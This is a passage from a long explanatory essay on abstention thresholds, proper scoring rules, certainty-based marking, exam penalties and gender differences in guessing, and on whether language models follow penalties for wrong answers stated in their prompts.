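A user with a threshold of 0.5 scores 0.09 out of a possible 0.25 with a model set at 0.9. A user with a threshold of 0.9 scores −0.75 with a model set at 0.5, when she could have scored 0.05. Too much caution can eliminate the benefit of using the model, but only too little caution can leave a user with less than the zero she would get from a model that always abstains. When a model with threshold t answers, it is right (1 + t)/2 of the time on average, and a user with threshold t* gains only if that exceeds t*. Someone who needs 90 per cent certainty is therefore better off with no model than with one whose threshold is below 0.8.

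Zero in the table means the user is as well off as if the model always abstained, which for the traveller means spending an hour on the platform. The table therefore understates how bad an overcautious model feels to someone with no other source.

Assuming an even spread of confidence simplifies the calculation but overstates the loss for some models. Only questions with confidence between t and t* contribute to the loss, because on all the others the model does what the user wants. With an even spread, 40 per cent of questions fall between 0.5 and 0.9. If a model is nearly sure or nearly clueless most of the time, and only 10 per cent of questions fall in that range, still evenly spread within it, the loss for the user who needs 0.9 drops from 0.8 to 0.2. Choosing the right threshold therefore matters most for a model that is often moderately sure.

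### Adding up different people's losses

In the two mismatches above, the losses of 0.8 from the low setting and 0.16 from the high one are in different units, so they don't show that a low setting does more harm. Each loss is measured in that user's own gain from a correct answer, which is 10 minutes for the accountant and 60 minutes for the traveller.

In minutes, the loss simplifies to

(r − w)(t − t*)²/2

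where r − w is the gap between a correct answer and a wrong one, 200 minutes for the accountant and 90 for the traveller. If both ask equally many questions, the common threshold that loses the fewest minutes in total is the average of their own thresholds weighted by those gaps, (200 × 0.95 + 90 × 0.33)/290, or about 0.76. At that setting the traveller gains about 12 minutes per question over an abstention, instead of the 20 he could have had. The accountant loses 3.4 minutes per question and should stop using the model.

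Even this compromise assumes that a minute matters equally to both users. It matters more to the traveller if he is on his way to a funeral, and nobody can tell from the score how much more. If each user sets their own threshold, nobody has to make that comparison.

### Stating a threshold or reading off a confidence

A user can set her own threshold in two ways. She can state it in the prompt and let the model decide whether to answer, which is how He and colleagues set up the task. Or the model can answer every question and report its confidence, and she can ignore any answer below her threshold. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried both in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*. The model they trained on stated thresholds hardly reacted to the number, so they turned to reported confidence.

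If the model's confidence is accurate, a stated threshold and a reported confidence lead to the same decisions. With a stated threshold, the user sees either an answer or "I don't know" and has no number to interpret. With a reported confidence, people with different thresholds can use the same response. The accountant and the traveller could read the same answer marked 0.7, and she would discard it while he acted on it. Users can also change their thresholds later without asking again, which suits a team that shares one set of answers.

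When a model reports its confidence, the user also still sees the answers she would reject. A tired accountant who had decided not to use answers marked 0.7 may use one anyway, because it is in front of her and the reference book isn't. Software can apply the threshold for her by hiding the answers below it.

The threshold can also apply to each part of a long answer. Applying it to the whole answer led to odd results with the 20-claim biography. Wu and colleagues have the model divide its response into steps, each with a confidence, and highlight those below the user's threshold. They don't replace a doubtful step with "I don't know", because the steps of a mathematical solution depend on one another and the text would stop making sense. A reader of the biography who needs 0.9 confidence would see more of it highlighted than one who needs 0.5, but both would have the whole text.

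### Scoring one report at every threshold

If the model reports a confidence, the scoring method has to reward honest reports even though each user's threshold is unknown. Wu and colleagues do this by averaging the report's score over all possible thresholds.

Let s be the reported confidence, and let y be 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. At each threshold t, the scorer counts the model as answering if s is above t and as abstaining otherwise. To keep the penalty bounded, the scorer rescales the payoffs to 1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 2t − 1 for an abstention. The threshold is still t, since (2t − 1 + 1)/(1 + 1) = t.

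Compared with abstaining, a correct answer is now worth 1 − (2t − 1) = 2(1 − t), and a wrong one −1 − (2t − 1) = −2t. Both are equal to 2(y − t). The model collects this amount at every threshold below s, where it counts as having answered. The abstention payoff itself, 2t − 1, averages to zero over all thresholds between 0 and 1, so it drops out. The average reward is therefore twice the integral of y − t from 0 to s:

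2∫₀ˢ (y − t) dt = 2sy − s²

Since y is either 0 or 1, y² equals y, and the result can be rewritten as

2sy − s² = y − (s − y)²

The reward is correctness minus the squared error of the reported confidence. Forecasters know the squared error as the Brier score.

| Reported confidence s | Reward if correct | Reward if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | −0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | −0.81 |
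| 1 | 1 | −1 |

If the model is right with probability q, its expected reward for reporting confidence s is q² − (s − q)², which is highest when s = q. Drawing a random threshold for each question, as in the earlier example, creates the same incentive, but one reported confidence covers all the thresholds at once. An honest report earns q² on average, which is small when the answer is probably wrong, so the model still gains by knowing more.

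The averaging treats every threshold between 0 and 1 as equally common. It also implicitly sets how much one user's gains and losses count relative to another's, because the rescaling gives every user the same gap of 2 between a correct answer and a wrong one. The original payoffs of 1, 0 and −t/(1 − t) instead give every user the same gain from a correct answer over an abstention. Averaging those payoffs would give a wrong answer a score of s + ln(1 − s), which is −3.6 at a reported confidence of 0.99, compared with −0.98 under the rescaled rule. Honest reports are best under either version, but the original payoffs give more weight to a cautious user's bad experience.

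Different assumptions about users give different rewards. Wu and colleagues also try a spread of thresholds with most of the weight near the two ends, on users who want a best guess and users who want near-certainty. This gives a logarithmic reward. If the spread runs from 0.01 to 0.99, a wrong answer loses 0.50 at a reported confidence of 0.9 and 1.00 at 0.99. Under the squared-error reward, the loss grows by only 0.17 between those two confidences. Reporting its true confidence is a model's best policy under any spread that includes every threshold. A developer who misjudges the users therefore still rewards honesty, but a model that can't be perfectly accurate will be most careful in the wrong part of the scale.

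### Certainty-based marking

Students have worked under a simpler version of this scheme since the 1990s. In *Confidence assessment in the teaching of basic science*, Gardner-Medwin described a system at University College London in which medical students rate their confidence in every answer as 1, 2 or 3. He later called it certainty-based marking.

| Level | Correct | Wrong | Best when confidence is | Expected mark at q = 0.5 | at q = 0.7 | at q = 0.9 |
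|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | below 2/3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 2 | −2 | 2/3 to 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| 3 | 3 | −6 | above 0.8 | −1.5 | 0.3 | 2.1 |

The cut-offs follow from how the marks change between levels. Going from level 1 to level 2 adds 1 mark to a correct answer and subtracts 2 more from a wrong one, which is a penalty of 2 and a threshold of 2/3. Going from level 2 to level 3 adds 1 and subtracts 4, so the threshold is 0.8. The scheme is the sum of three ordinary tests with penalties of 0, 2 and 4, so it covers three thresholds, while the integral covers all of them.

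The students in the first trial used the levels well. Gardner-Medwin collected data from 107 anonymous practice sessions on a bank of 376 true-or-false physiology questions, in the seven weeks before exams. Students skipped 7 per cent of the questions and answered 26 per cent at level 1, 20 per cent at level 2 and 48 per cent at level 3. Their answers were right 56 per cent of the time at level 1, 71 per cent at level 2 and 83 per cent at level 3, each within the range where that level is the best choice. Men used level 3 for 58 per cent of the questions and women for 31 per cent, but the men also knew more (71 per cent correct against 64). At each level, the two groups were right about equally often.

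An average can fall within the right range even when some individuals fall outside it. In four sessions, the students' success rate at level 3 was more than three standard deviations below the rate expected from an 80 per cent chance of success. The students were also volunteers, practising with nothing at stake.

The published percentages are enough to estimate what these answers would be worth to a reader who relies on them and loses 1 point for each wrong one (a threshold of 0.5), and to a reader who loses 4 (a threshold of 0.8).

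| Answers the reader uses | Share of questions | Accuracy | Points per 100 questions, c = 1 | Points per 100 questions, c = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All levels | 94% | 73% | 43 | −33 |
| Levels 2 and 3 | 68% | 79% | 40 | −2 |
| Level 3 only | 48% | 83% | 32 | 7 |

The bolder reader should use every answer, while the cautious one should use only the level 3 answers and would lose heavily by using the rest. The students only had to report three levels of confidence with fair accuracy, without needing to know which reader they were serving.

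The scheme moved from practice sessions into real exams. *Analysis of exams using certainty-based marking* (Gardner-Medwin, 2006) reports that the college had used it in 17 first- and second-year medical exams, each with more than 300 students and 250 to 300 true-or-false questions. Moodle, a widely used course software system, now offers the same marks, with 0 for no response. Moodle's *Using certainty-based marking* gives the levels as probabilities and avoids words like "sure" and "very sure", because they mean different things to different people.

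### OpenAI's ranking of answers

Chatbots mostly express uncertainty in words. In the October 27, 2025 version of the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how it wants its models to behave, OpenAI (2025) told models to use phrases such as "I think" or "it might be" and to avoid percentages unless a user or developer asked for them. A user who wanted to apply her own threshold would therefore have to ask for a number first.

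The same version ranked five outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. It gave them no numerical values, but suppose a user values them at 1, 0.75, 0, −0.75 and −3. Without hedging, the model should answer when its confidence is above 0.75 and otherwise abstain. With hedging, it should abstain below 0.5, hedge between 0.5 and 0.9, and answer plainly above 0.9. With hedging, the user sees more answers and can tell which ones to check, and to that extent she applies her own threshold.

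OpenAI also asked models to consider how unsure they were and what a wrong answer could lead to, from slight embarrassment to serious physical harm, rather than leave the stakes entirely to the user. In one of its examples, a user sends a blurry photograph of a pill bottle and asks what the pill is for. OpenAI approves of asking for the name of the medicine and counts guessing that it looks like ibuprofen as a violation.

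In another example, which doesn't fit the ranking neatly, the user sets a very hard competition problem. A flawed solution that admits to a doubtful assumption counts as having minor issues, while just saying the question is too hard counts as a violation. The ranking alone would put giving no answer above giving a hedged wrong one. Presumably OpenAI thinks that someone who sets a hard problem wants an attempt, and so has a lower threshold than someone asking about a pill.

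On October 29, 2026, OpenAI replaced this with a version organised around five values, announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. According to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, the revision calls on models to be transparent about what they do and don't know and to help users make their own decisions. It also says more about learning from context. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) describes an example in which a model compares job offers using priorities the person mentioned earlier, such as predictable hours, provided it shows these assumptions and lets the person correct them. A model could handle thresholds the same way. It might note that the accountant has been strict about tax questions before, state that it is withholding answers below 0.95 confidence, and let her change the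 figure.

### The case for a common default

This case assumes that people know their own thresholds, and few do. The accountant could name hers only because the example gave her losses in minutes. A real accountant would have to estimate how often an error gets through, how long it takes to fix, and how long she would take to find the answer herself. If asked for a number, she may well type 0.99 because it sounds responsible.

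If a user's true threshold is 0.75 and the model's confidence is evenly spread, setting the threshold to 0.99 makes the model refuse almost everything, and she gets 0.01 of a possible 0.125. Any default between 0.6 and 0.9 would get her at least 0.08. The loss grows with the square of the distance between the threshold used and her true threshold, so a default serves people better than their own settings if it is typically closer to their true thresholds.

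The software could reduce the error by asking how many correct answers would make up for one wrong one, instead of asking for a probability. A user who replies "four" has set a penalty of 4, which implies a threshold of 0.8. But the reply is still a guess about the harm from wrong answers, which she may never have estimated. The same penalty will also suit some of her questions and not others, and few people would change the setting between a question about a pill and one about a pop song.

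A default is also easier to audit. If a model answers only when its confidence is above 0.75, an auditor can check its accuracy and coverage once on a large set of questions. When every user can choose any threshold, the auditor has to repeat the check across the scale, and high thresholds are the hardest to check. At 0.99, a model that behaves well makes fewer than one error in a hundred answers, so an auditor needs thousands of answers to tell it from a model that makes two. Users can also learn from experience how far to trust a model whose caution doesn't change.

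Most people who want user-set thresholds would accept a default that users can override. In 2025, OpenAI's Model Spec treated its approach to uncertainty as a guideline, meaning a default that users can easily change. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new versions of the Spec in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found that guidelines are still weak defaults, which a user can override without an explicit instruction. OpenAI also wanted models to mention a default when it seemed to be getting in a user's way, which would help people who don't know they can change it.

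Letting users override the threshold creates a problem when errors harm someone other than the user. The accountant's client bears some of the cost of a bad return, and a wrong figure on an elevator's capacity sign endangers the people riding in it. A user who finds abstentions annoying may pick a threshold that is right for her but far too low for them. In such cases a developer has a reason to set a floor, for example 0.95 in a pharmacy's software, and let the pharmacist choose a higher threshold but not a lower one.

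## What people do when exams penalise wrong answers

Answering a question raises a test-taker's expected score when their confidence is above the threshold. Economists have studied whether people follow this rule, both in laboratories and in entrance exams where a few points decide who gets a university place. Many people leave too many questions blank and lose points as a result. Findings differ on how many points they lose and whether women lose more than men.

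### Why people leave questions blank

A student may leave a question blank because she is unsure of every option, because she underrates her chance of being right, or because she dislikes the risk of losing points. Suppose a question has four options, a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses half a point, so the threshold for answering is 1/3. If her favourite option has a 30 per cent chance of being right and she knows it, she should leave the question blank, since answering would lose 0.05 points on average. If she thinks the chance is 30 per cent but it is really 50, she gives up an expected gain of 0.25 points by leaving it blank. She gives up the same amount if she knows the chance is 50 per cent but leaves it blank to avoid the risk of losing half a point.

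Blanks look the same to the marker, but they have different causes and need different remedies. Practice with feedback could correct a student's misjudged confidence, and a smaller penalty would help a student who dislikes risk. A student who leaves a blank because she knows she has only a 30 per cent chance needs no help. Under the traditional penalty of 1/(k − 1) on a question with k options, she would have no such reason to omit, because Budescu and Bar-Hillel show that a person always gives her favourite option at least a 1/k chance, which is enough to break even. Blanks under that penalty therefore come from a dislike of risk, bad advice or a shortage of time.

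Dislike of risk raises the threshold. Let G be how much better a student would feel about her score after a right answer than after a blank, and let L be how much worse she would feel after a wrong answer. She answers when qG is larger than (1 − q)L, so her effective threshold is

L/(G + L)

For someone who cares only about the average score, G is 1 and L is c, so the threshold is again c/(1 + c). Now suppose a student values her score at its square root, so each extra point matters less to her than the one before. She has 1 point and one question left, and the penalty is 1/3. A blank leaves her with 1 point, which she values at 1. A right answer would take her to 2 points, which she values at 1.414, so G is 0.414. A wrong answer would take her to 0.667 points, which she values at 0.816, so L is 0.184. Her effective threshold is therefore 0.184/0.598, or about 0.31, instead of 0.25. At a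 confidence of 0.28, answering would gain her 0.04 points on average, but she prefers to leave the question blank.

The effect shrinks quickly as she accumulates points. The table also shows her threshold if the examiner gives a quarter point for a blank instead of deducting a third of a point for an error. Both schemes set a threshold of 0.25 for someone who is indifferent to risk.

| Points she already has | Effective threshold, penalty of 1/3 | Effective threshold, credit of 1/4 for a blank |
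|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.307 | 0.285 |
| 4 | 0.265 | 0.261 |
| 16 | 0.254 | 0.253 |

A student who thinks about her total in this way should follow the arithmetic closely on a long exam, but one who dreads each lost point, like the earlier student with a threshold of 0.4 under this penalty, keeps the same threshold however many points she has. If students omit many questions on long exams, dread of each loss is therefore a more plausible reason than a general preference for a safe total.

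### Measuring confidence and risk separately

To find out which cause is at work, a researcher has to know what people would have answered and how sure they were. Baldiga (2012), in *Gender Differences in Willingness to Guess*, collected both from 191 men and 215 women at a Harvard Business School laboratory. They took a test of 20 four-option history questions adapted from practice papers for the SAT II, a set of American subject exams. Some participants lost nothing for a wrong answer, and others lost a quarter point, which puts the threshold at 0.2. Even with that penalty, a blind guess gains 1/16 of a point on average, so anyone who wanted the highest average score should have answered every question. Each point was worth 50 cents if that part of the session was randomly chosen for payment at the end.

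Next, the subjects accepted or declined 20 gambles with the same payoffs as the test questions. If they accepted a gamble with a 40 per cent chance of success, for example, they won a point if a random number from 1 to 100 was 40 or lower, and otherwise lost a quarter point. Finally, they saw the 20 questions again and had to answer all of them. For each question, they also named the lowest accuracy at which they would let a robot, whose accuracy was random, answer for them. Subjects do best by naming their true confidence, for the same reason that a random threshold rewards a model for acting on accurate confidence.

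Without a penalty, only one of 102 people left anything blank. With the penalty, the average number of blanks depended on sex and on whether the experimenter had presented the test as an SAT:

| Presentation, c = 1/4 | Blanks by men | Blanks by women |
|---|---|---|
| Plain history questions | 2.00 | 3.68 |
| Presented as an SAT | 1.06 | 2.04 |

When subjects had to answer the questions they had left blank, they got 39 per cent right, so they had lost an average of about 0.24 points for each blank. Women scored nearly half a point lower on the 20 questions than men who had the same number of right answers in the compulsory round. This gap was about a tenth of a standard deviation and put the women nearly five places lower in a ranking of roughly 150 people.

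Low confidence doesn't explain these blanks. Men's and women's average stated confidence on the questions they had skipped ranged from 54 to 62 per cent, depending on the group, while the threshold was 20 per cent. They weren't underrating themselves, since they got fewer of those questions right than they expected. They gave these figures on a second look at the questions and may have felt less sure the first time, but the gap is very wide. Women were no less confident than men with the same answers.

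People were strongly averse to risk in the gambles. On average, the riskiest gamble that men accepted had a 39 per cent chance of success, and the riskiest that women accepted had a 43 per cent chance. With a loss of a quarter point, those cut-offs imply that a lost point matters roughly 2.6 times as much as a gained one to men and 3.1 times as much to women. The same people took more risks on the exam questions. About 65 per cent of the men and 80 per cent of the women declined a gamble with a 30 per cent chance of success, but both groups skipped fewer than half of the questions on which they were about 30 per cent sure. A threshold measured with dice is therefore a poor guide to the one a person uses in an exam.

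Risk preferences explain only part of the gap between men and women. Given the same knowledge, a woman was more than twice as likely as a man to skip a question. Given the same confidence and taste for gambles as well, she was still about a third more likely to skip it. In the 2014 journal version of *Gender Differences in Willingness to Guess*, Baldiga estimates that risk preferences explain less than half of the gap. She suggests that women may expect to be judged more harshly for asserting themselves, or may find a wrong answer more embarrassing than a missed chance, but she had no data to test either idea. In her pilot sessions, 66 people could mark "I don't know" and add their best guess, and women did so nearly twice as often as men.

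The SAT presentation cut the average number of blanks by more than 40 per cent without changing any payoff. Baldiga thinks it may have reminded people of the College Board's advice to guess after ruling out an option. Both men and women left fewer blanks, but in the weaker half of those who took this version, women still left 3.09 on average, compared with 1.08 for men.

This evidence comes from a laboratory, where the stakes were a few dollars and there was no time limit. It shows that people leave questions blank when they should answer, and that dislike of risk is only one cause. It can't show how much candidates lose this way in an exam they have spent a year preparing for.

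### The Turkish university entrance exam

Turkey's university entrance exam deducted a quarter point for each wrong answer on questions with five options, so the threshold was 0.2, the same as the chance of guessing correctly at random. In *Hit or Miss*, Akyol, Key and Krishna (2022) estimated candidates' own thresholds from this exam without seeing their answers to individual questions. They used the fact that skipping, together with the penalty, makes some total scores much more common than others.

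For example, on a 45-question test with a quarter-point penalty for wrong answers, a candidate who answers everything and gets R right scores 1.25R − 11.25, so her possible scores are 1.25 points apart, such as 20, 21.25 and 22.5. A candidate who skips one question can instead score 20.25 or 21.5. If nobody skipped, only every fifth quarter-point score would occur, and the more people skip, the more the scores in between fill up. The height of the peaks therefore depends on how often candidates skip, and a model of how they choose turns it into an estimate of how sure they need to be before they answer.

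The estimated thresholds are close to the 20 per cent that the arithmetic gives. In their summary for VoxEU, Akyol and colleagues report that a high-ability man would skip a question unless he was about 26 per cent sure of the answer, and a high-ability woman unless she was about 27 per cent sure. Thresholds rise with ability. By the conversion used for the laboratory gambles, these candidates acted as though losing a point mattered about 1.4 or 1.5 times as much as gaining one.

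Akyol and colleagues say the effect on scores is small because men and women choose differently only when their best answer has a 26 to 27 per cent chance of being right, and such an answer gains little. At 26.5 per cent, it gains 0.08 points on average. If a woman's confidence were spread evenly between 20 and 100 per cent, an average of about 0.6 questions out of her 45 would fall between 26 and 27 per cent, and she would lose about 0.05 points compared with a man. She would lose about 0.17 points compared with a risk-neutral candidate.

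Their simulations of other scoring rules led to the same conclusion. Removing or raising the penalty hardly changed the proportion of men among the top scorers, but a higher penalty selected abler students. Raising it from 0.25 to 1 improved selection about as much as lengthening the exam from 45 to 70 questions. *Hit or miss* concludes in its abstract that a higher penalty adds precision with minimal gender bias.

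This method can't distinguish dislike of risk from misjudged confidence, because nobody asked the candidates how sure they were. A woman who underrates her answers and one who dislikes risk would leave the same blanks, and both would appear in the model as dislike of risk. Another study of Turkish admissions tests, *Gender differences in leaving questions blank on high-stakes standardized tests*, suggests that self-assessment matters. Men were more likely than women with the same number of right answers to call themselves good at mathematics, science and social science, but less likely to call themselves good at literature. Women also left more blanks than men in the first three subjects and fewer in literature. A general dislike of risk can't explain that reversal, because it would make women skip more questions in every subject.

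### When only a place counts

Nine Finnish universities that teach business and economics used a joint entrance exam with four options per question and the payoffs of the earlier example: 1 point for a right answer, −0.5 for a wrong one and 0 for a blank. A blind guess loses 0.125 points on average. In *Gender Differences in Strategic Behaviour under Competitive Pressure*, Pekkarinen (2014) argues that applicants care about getting in, which doesn't always mean seeking the highest average score, so the right number of blanks depends on how many points each of them needs.

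An applicant needs 14 points and is certain of 12 answers. On each of eight other questions, she is 30 per cent sure of her best guess. Under the threshold rule she should leave all eight blank, but then she would certainly be rejected. If she answers them, her score falls by 0.4 points on average, but she gets in if at least four are right, which happens about 19 per cent of the time. An applicant who is certain of 14 answers should leave the same eight questions blank, because she already has enough points.

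The points required varied widely. The universities gave applicants up to 44 starting points, mostly for their school-leaving grades. They filled 60 per cent of places on starting points plus exam points, and 40 per cent on the exam alone. Pekkarinen used a statistical model of ability and difficulty to estimate each applicant's chance of getting each question right, then worked out how many answers would have given that applicant the best chance of a place.

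Women strayed further than men from the estimated best number of questions to answer, by answering too few. They started with more points than men on average but tended to lose this advantage in the exam. They scored lower than men with the same starting points and were less likely to get in. The model behind the estimate uses only an applicant's general ability and the difficulty of the question, whereas she may also know that she hasn't read a chapter. It would then recommend too many answers, but for both sexes, so the comparison between them is more reliable than the number itself.

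The Finnish case also suggests another explanation for the Turkish thresholds. Strong candidates who are already above the line for a good university have reason to avoid gambles, while weak candidates have reason to take them. Akyol and colleagues expected this pattern and found that thresholds rise with ability. Some of what they measure as dislike of risk may therefore be sound strategy.

### Taking points away or giving points for blanks

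An examiner who worries about cautious students might prefer to reward blanks instead of penalising wrong answers, since nobody then loses a point they already had. The choice makes no difference for risk-neutral students, but for the student in the first table, the penalty raises the threshold slightly more than the credit does. Espinosa Alejos and Gardeazabal tested the two rules in a field experiment, in which students took multiple-choice exams under one or the other. The differences in behaviour between the rules were consistent with risk aversion, as their theory predicts. The number of blanks also depended on the students' knowledge and sex, so switching rules doesn't affect everybody equally.

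Credit for blanks can still harm cautious students. Iriberri and Rey-Biel (2019), in *Brave Boys and Play-it-Safe Girls*, ran an experiment on about 10,000 mathematics tests and found that rewarding blanks widened the gap between girls and boys. Risk aversion was the main factor. A cautious student who would answer when errors and blanks both score 0 has to give up a sure gain to answer when blanks earn credit.

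Since the SAT dropped its penalty for wrong answers, students who are running out of time have had to stop reading and fill in the remaining answers at random. *A better way to fill in those missing bubbles in the standardized test* (January 2026) proposes giving a quarter point for each blank. A student with 12 unread questions would get 3 points for certain, while random answers would typically score between 1.5 and 4.5. The change would remove that luck and the scramble at the end. It would also raise the confidence threshold for answering from 0 to 0.25 for everybody, and the experiment by Iriberri and Rey-Biel suggests that boys and girls would respond differently. A fairer version might give the quarter point only for questions at the end that a student never reached.

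### Precision against bias

Chile removed the penalty for wrong answers from its national university entrance exam. According to Coffman and Klinowski (2020), in *The impact of penalties for wrong answers on the gender gap in test scores*, the gap between men and women in questions skipped then shrank by 70 per cent. Among the top fifth of students, that gap shrank by 79 per cent and the gap in scores shrank by 13 per cent.

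In both Chile and Turkey, men and women skipped questions at different rates, but the resulting difference in scores was much smaller. The effect in Chile was still not negligible. The penalty explained only 13 per cent of the score gap between men and women among the strongest students, but that could decide who gets into the most selective courses.

Perrone and Funk (2016), in *Gender Differences in Academic Performance*, report a contrasting result from an experiment at a Spanish university. They gave more than 500 microeconomics students a final exam with a penalty on one part and none on the other, and varied at random which questions carried it. Women did better than men on both parts, and their lead was larger on the part with the penalty. Risk aversion changed how students answered but not their overall scores. More able students did relatively better under the penalty, and in this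 course they were more likely to be women. The effect of a penalty on a group thus depends on the group's knowledge as well as its attitude to risk, and these can have opposite effects.

Making a penalty milder doesn't help everybody. In *Gender Differences in Willingness to Guess Revisited*, Diez-Rituerto, Gardeazabal and colleagues studied highly trained candidates in a professional exam before and after it reduced the number of options, which raised the average score of a blind guess to 0. They found that women answered fewer questions than men, and that the change put the sexes on an equal footing only among candidates who answered most of the questions, not among those who left many blanks and presumably had the most to gain from answering. Conde-Ruiz, Ganuza and García (2020) concluded from Spain's 2019 exam for trainee doctors that the women who would answer more questions if they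 were bolder are probably not those with the best results.

Most of these studies compare the average man with the average woman, which hides the people who lose most. The loss grows with the square of the distance between a person's threshold and the correct one. On the earlier assumptions, a Turkish candidate who needed to be 50 per cent sure would lose about 3.2 points on 45 questions, roughly 25 times as much as one who needed to be 26 per cent sure. Baldiga's subjects differed that much from one another. Most men answered every question, and in the plain version the standard deviation of the number of blanks was larger than the mean for each sex. A very cautious man or woman can therefore lose a place because of a penalty even if it leaves the proportion of men and women unchanged.

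The evidence for the gain in precision is weaker than the evidence of bias. The gain comes from simulations that assume candidates facing a penalty of 1 have the same attitudes that Akyol and colleagues estimated under a penalty of 0.25. That assumption may not hold, because when Baldiga tried a penalty of 1 on a small number of people, men's behaviour varied far more than it did at 0.25.

The simulations count against the harshest criticism of penalties. Bar-Hillel and colleagues argue that penalising errors is a dominated practice, meaning that an alternative does at least as well in every respect. If a higher penalty selects abler students, number-right scoring, which has no penalty, doesn't dominate it. But Bar-Hillel and colleagues also argue that penalties lead test-takers into a mistake, and Baldiga's data strongly support this. Test-takers gave up about a quarter of a point on average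 for each question they left blank.

An exam board that wants more precise scores could write more questions instead of penalising wrong answers. This would cost the board money, as Akyol and colleagues note, but it wouldn't disadvantage the most cautious candidates. The evidence favours dropping the traditional penalty, under which leaving a blank can't raise a candidate's expected score, and telling everyone to answer every question. A penalty high enough to make leaving a blank sometimes the right choice is easier to defend, but only if the board publishes the confidence threshold and lets candidates practise with it.

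### What carries over to language models

The fairness argument doesn't directly apply to benchmarks, because a language model has no exam nerves and no university place to lose. The precision argument is also much weaker. If a test-taker has an even chance on each of 45 questions, luck typically moves their accuracy by about 7.5 percentage points in either direction. On the 4,326 questions of SimpleQA, luck moves it by less than 1 point. A large benchmark doesn't need a penalty to reduce noise, so the reason for one must be that wrong answers do harm.

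Misjudged confidence carries over from people to language models, and so does sensitivity to presentation. Calling a history quiz an SAT changed how many questions people skipped, although the payoffs were the same. The small language models Moon tested were similarly sensitive to how the prompt offered the option of abstaining. Tests of people or models should therefore vary the wording and the payoffs one at a time.

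Baldiga's compulsory second round is also easy to repeat with models, which can take it without remembering the first. When Kalai and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to guess, about 9 per cent of the additional answers were right, so answering would have lost points under any penalty above about 0.1. Leaving questions blank was therefore mostly sensible for the model, but mostly a mistake for Baldiga's subjects, who were right 39 per cent of the time when forced to answer. Part of the difference comes from the questions, since Baldiga's had four options, which makes a blind guess right a quarter of the time, and the model's test, SimpleQA, offers none.

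The people in these studies usually answered too few questions under penalties between 1/4 and 1/2, while Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 answered too many under penalties of 3 and 9. The penalties are too different for a direct comparison. Some of Gardner-Medwin's medical students also claimed the highest certainty far too often when an error lost 6 marks. To tell whether a model that answers too many questions is overconfident or ignores the penalty, a researcher can ask it for an answer and a confidence on every question, then compare these with its choices when it could abstain.

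## Whether language models follow a stated penalty

Stating a penalty in the question is useful only if models change their behaviour when the penalty changes. In the SimpleQA experiment by Kalai and colleagues, four leading models abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but not enough to keep their scores above zero at penalties of 3 and 9. Other researchers have put penalties as high as 100 in the prompt and found that the models' behaviour barely changed.

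### Three ways to fail

To follow a stated penalty, a model has to estimate how likely its answer is to be right, work out whether answering has a positive expected score, and act on the result. It can fail at any of these steps.

If the penalty is 4, the threshold is 0.8, and a model whose best answer has a 60 per cent chance of being right should abstain, because answering would score 0.6 − 4 × 0.4 = −1 point on average. Three models could answer anyway for different reasons and lose the same number of points. The first is overconfident, puts the chance at 90 per cent, and expects to gain 0.5 points. The second correctly puts the chance at 60 per cent, but answers because that is better than even, without working out the expected score. The third works out that it will lose a point on average and still answers.

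The three failures need different remedies. Better calibration would help the first model. The second might do better if the prompt stated the threshold of 80 per cent instead of the penalty of 4, because it would not have to calculate the threshold. Neither change would help the third, but software could ask it for its confidence and hide any answer given with less than 80 per cent. To find out which failure is responsible, a researcher has to remove one or two steps from the task or record the model's confidence alongside its decision.

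### Quiz questions and pure gambles

In *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?*, Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025) told models how many points they would get for a correct answer, a wrong answer and a refusal, and asked them to score as high as possible. Models could refuse by answering N. (This is a different team from the Wu and colleagues who trained a model to report its confidence.) The main test covered six models from 2024, all now superseded: GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Haiku, and Gemini 1.5 Pro and Flash. The four-option questions came from three benchmarks: MedQA (medical licensing questions), MMLU (57 subjects) and GPQA (graduate-level physics, chemistry and biology).

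The table shows the six models' average scores on the 448 GPQA questions, where a refusal always earned 0 and answering every question correctly scores 1. In the last column, the models got separate prompts for answering, estimating confidence and deciding whether to answer or refuse.

| Points for correct / wrong | Penalty c | Threshold t | Not told the payoffs | Told the payoffs | Told, with separate prompts |
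|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 / −8 | 8 | 0.89 | −3.66 | −3.47 | −1.31 |
| 1 / −4 | 4 | 0.80 | −1.59 | −1.52 | −0.94 |
| 4 / −1 | 1/4 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.30 |
| 8 / −1 | 1/8 | 0.11 | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.36 |

Telling the models about a penalty of 8 raised their average score by only 0.19. Refusing about 5 per cent of the questions at random would have raised it by the same amount. The models got roughly half of the questions right when they didn't know the payoffs, so with a threshold of 0.89 they should have refused far more than 5 per cent. The gains on MedQA and MMLU at the same penalty were about 0.05.

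The failure is clearer in two extreme settings. When a correct answer earned nothing and a wrong one lost a point, answering could never gain anything, but the models refused only 6 to 42 per cent of the GPQA questions. When a correct answer earned a point and a wrong one lost nothing, they should have answered everything, but they refused some questions.

Wu and colleagues then offered the same payoffs in a gamble with no question to answer. The prompt described four boxes, one of which held a prize, and the model could pick a box or decline. The researchers reworded the prompt in 100 ways, with temple doors, stage curtains or playing cards in place of boxes. When a pick could only lose points, the models declined 93 to 99 per cent of the time. They also nearly always declined in the gambles that matched penalties of 4 and 8.

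The gamble clearly has a one in four chance of success, so the model doesn't have to estimate its own confidence. The models declined bad gambles, so they could evidently compare gains and losses and act on the result, at least when the task contained nothing else. When a correct answer earned nothing, no arithmetic was needed, because any doubt was a reason to refuse. Inability to do the arithmetic therefore can't explain why the models answered so many GPQA questions in that setting. Poor confidence estimates could explain it only if the models were completely certain of those answers, and even then answering would have gained them nothing.

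### What separate prompts repaired

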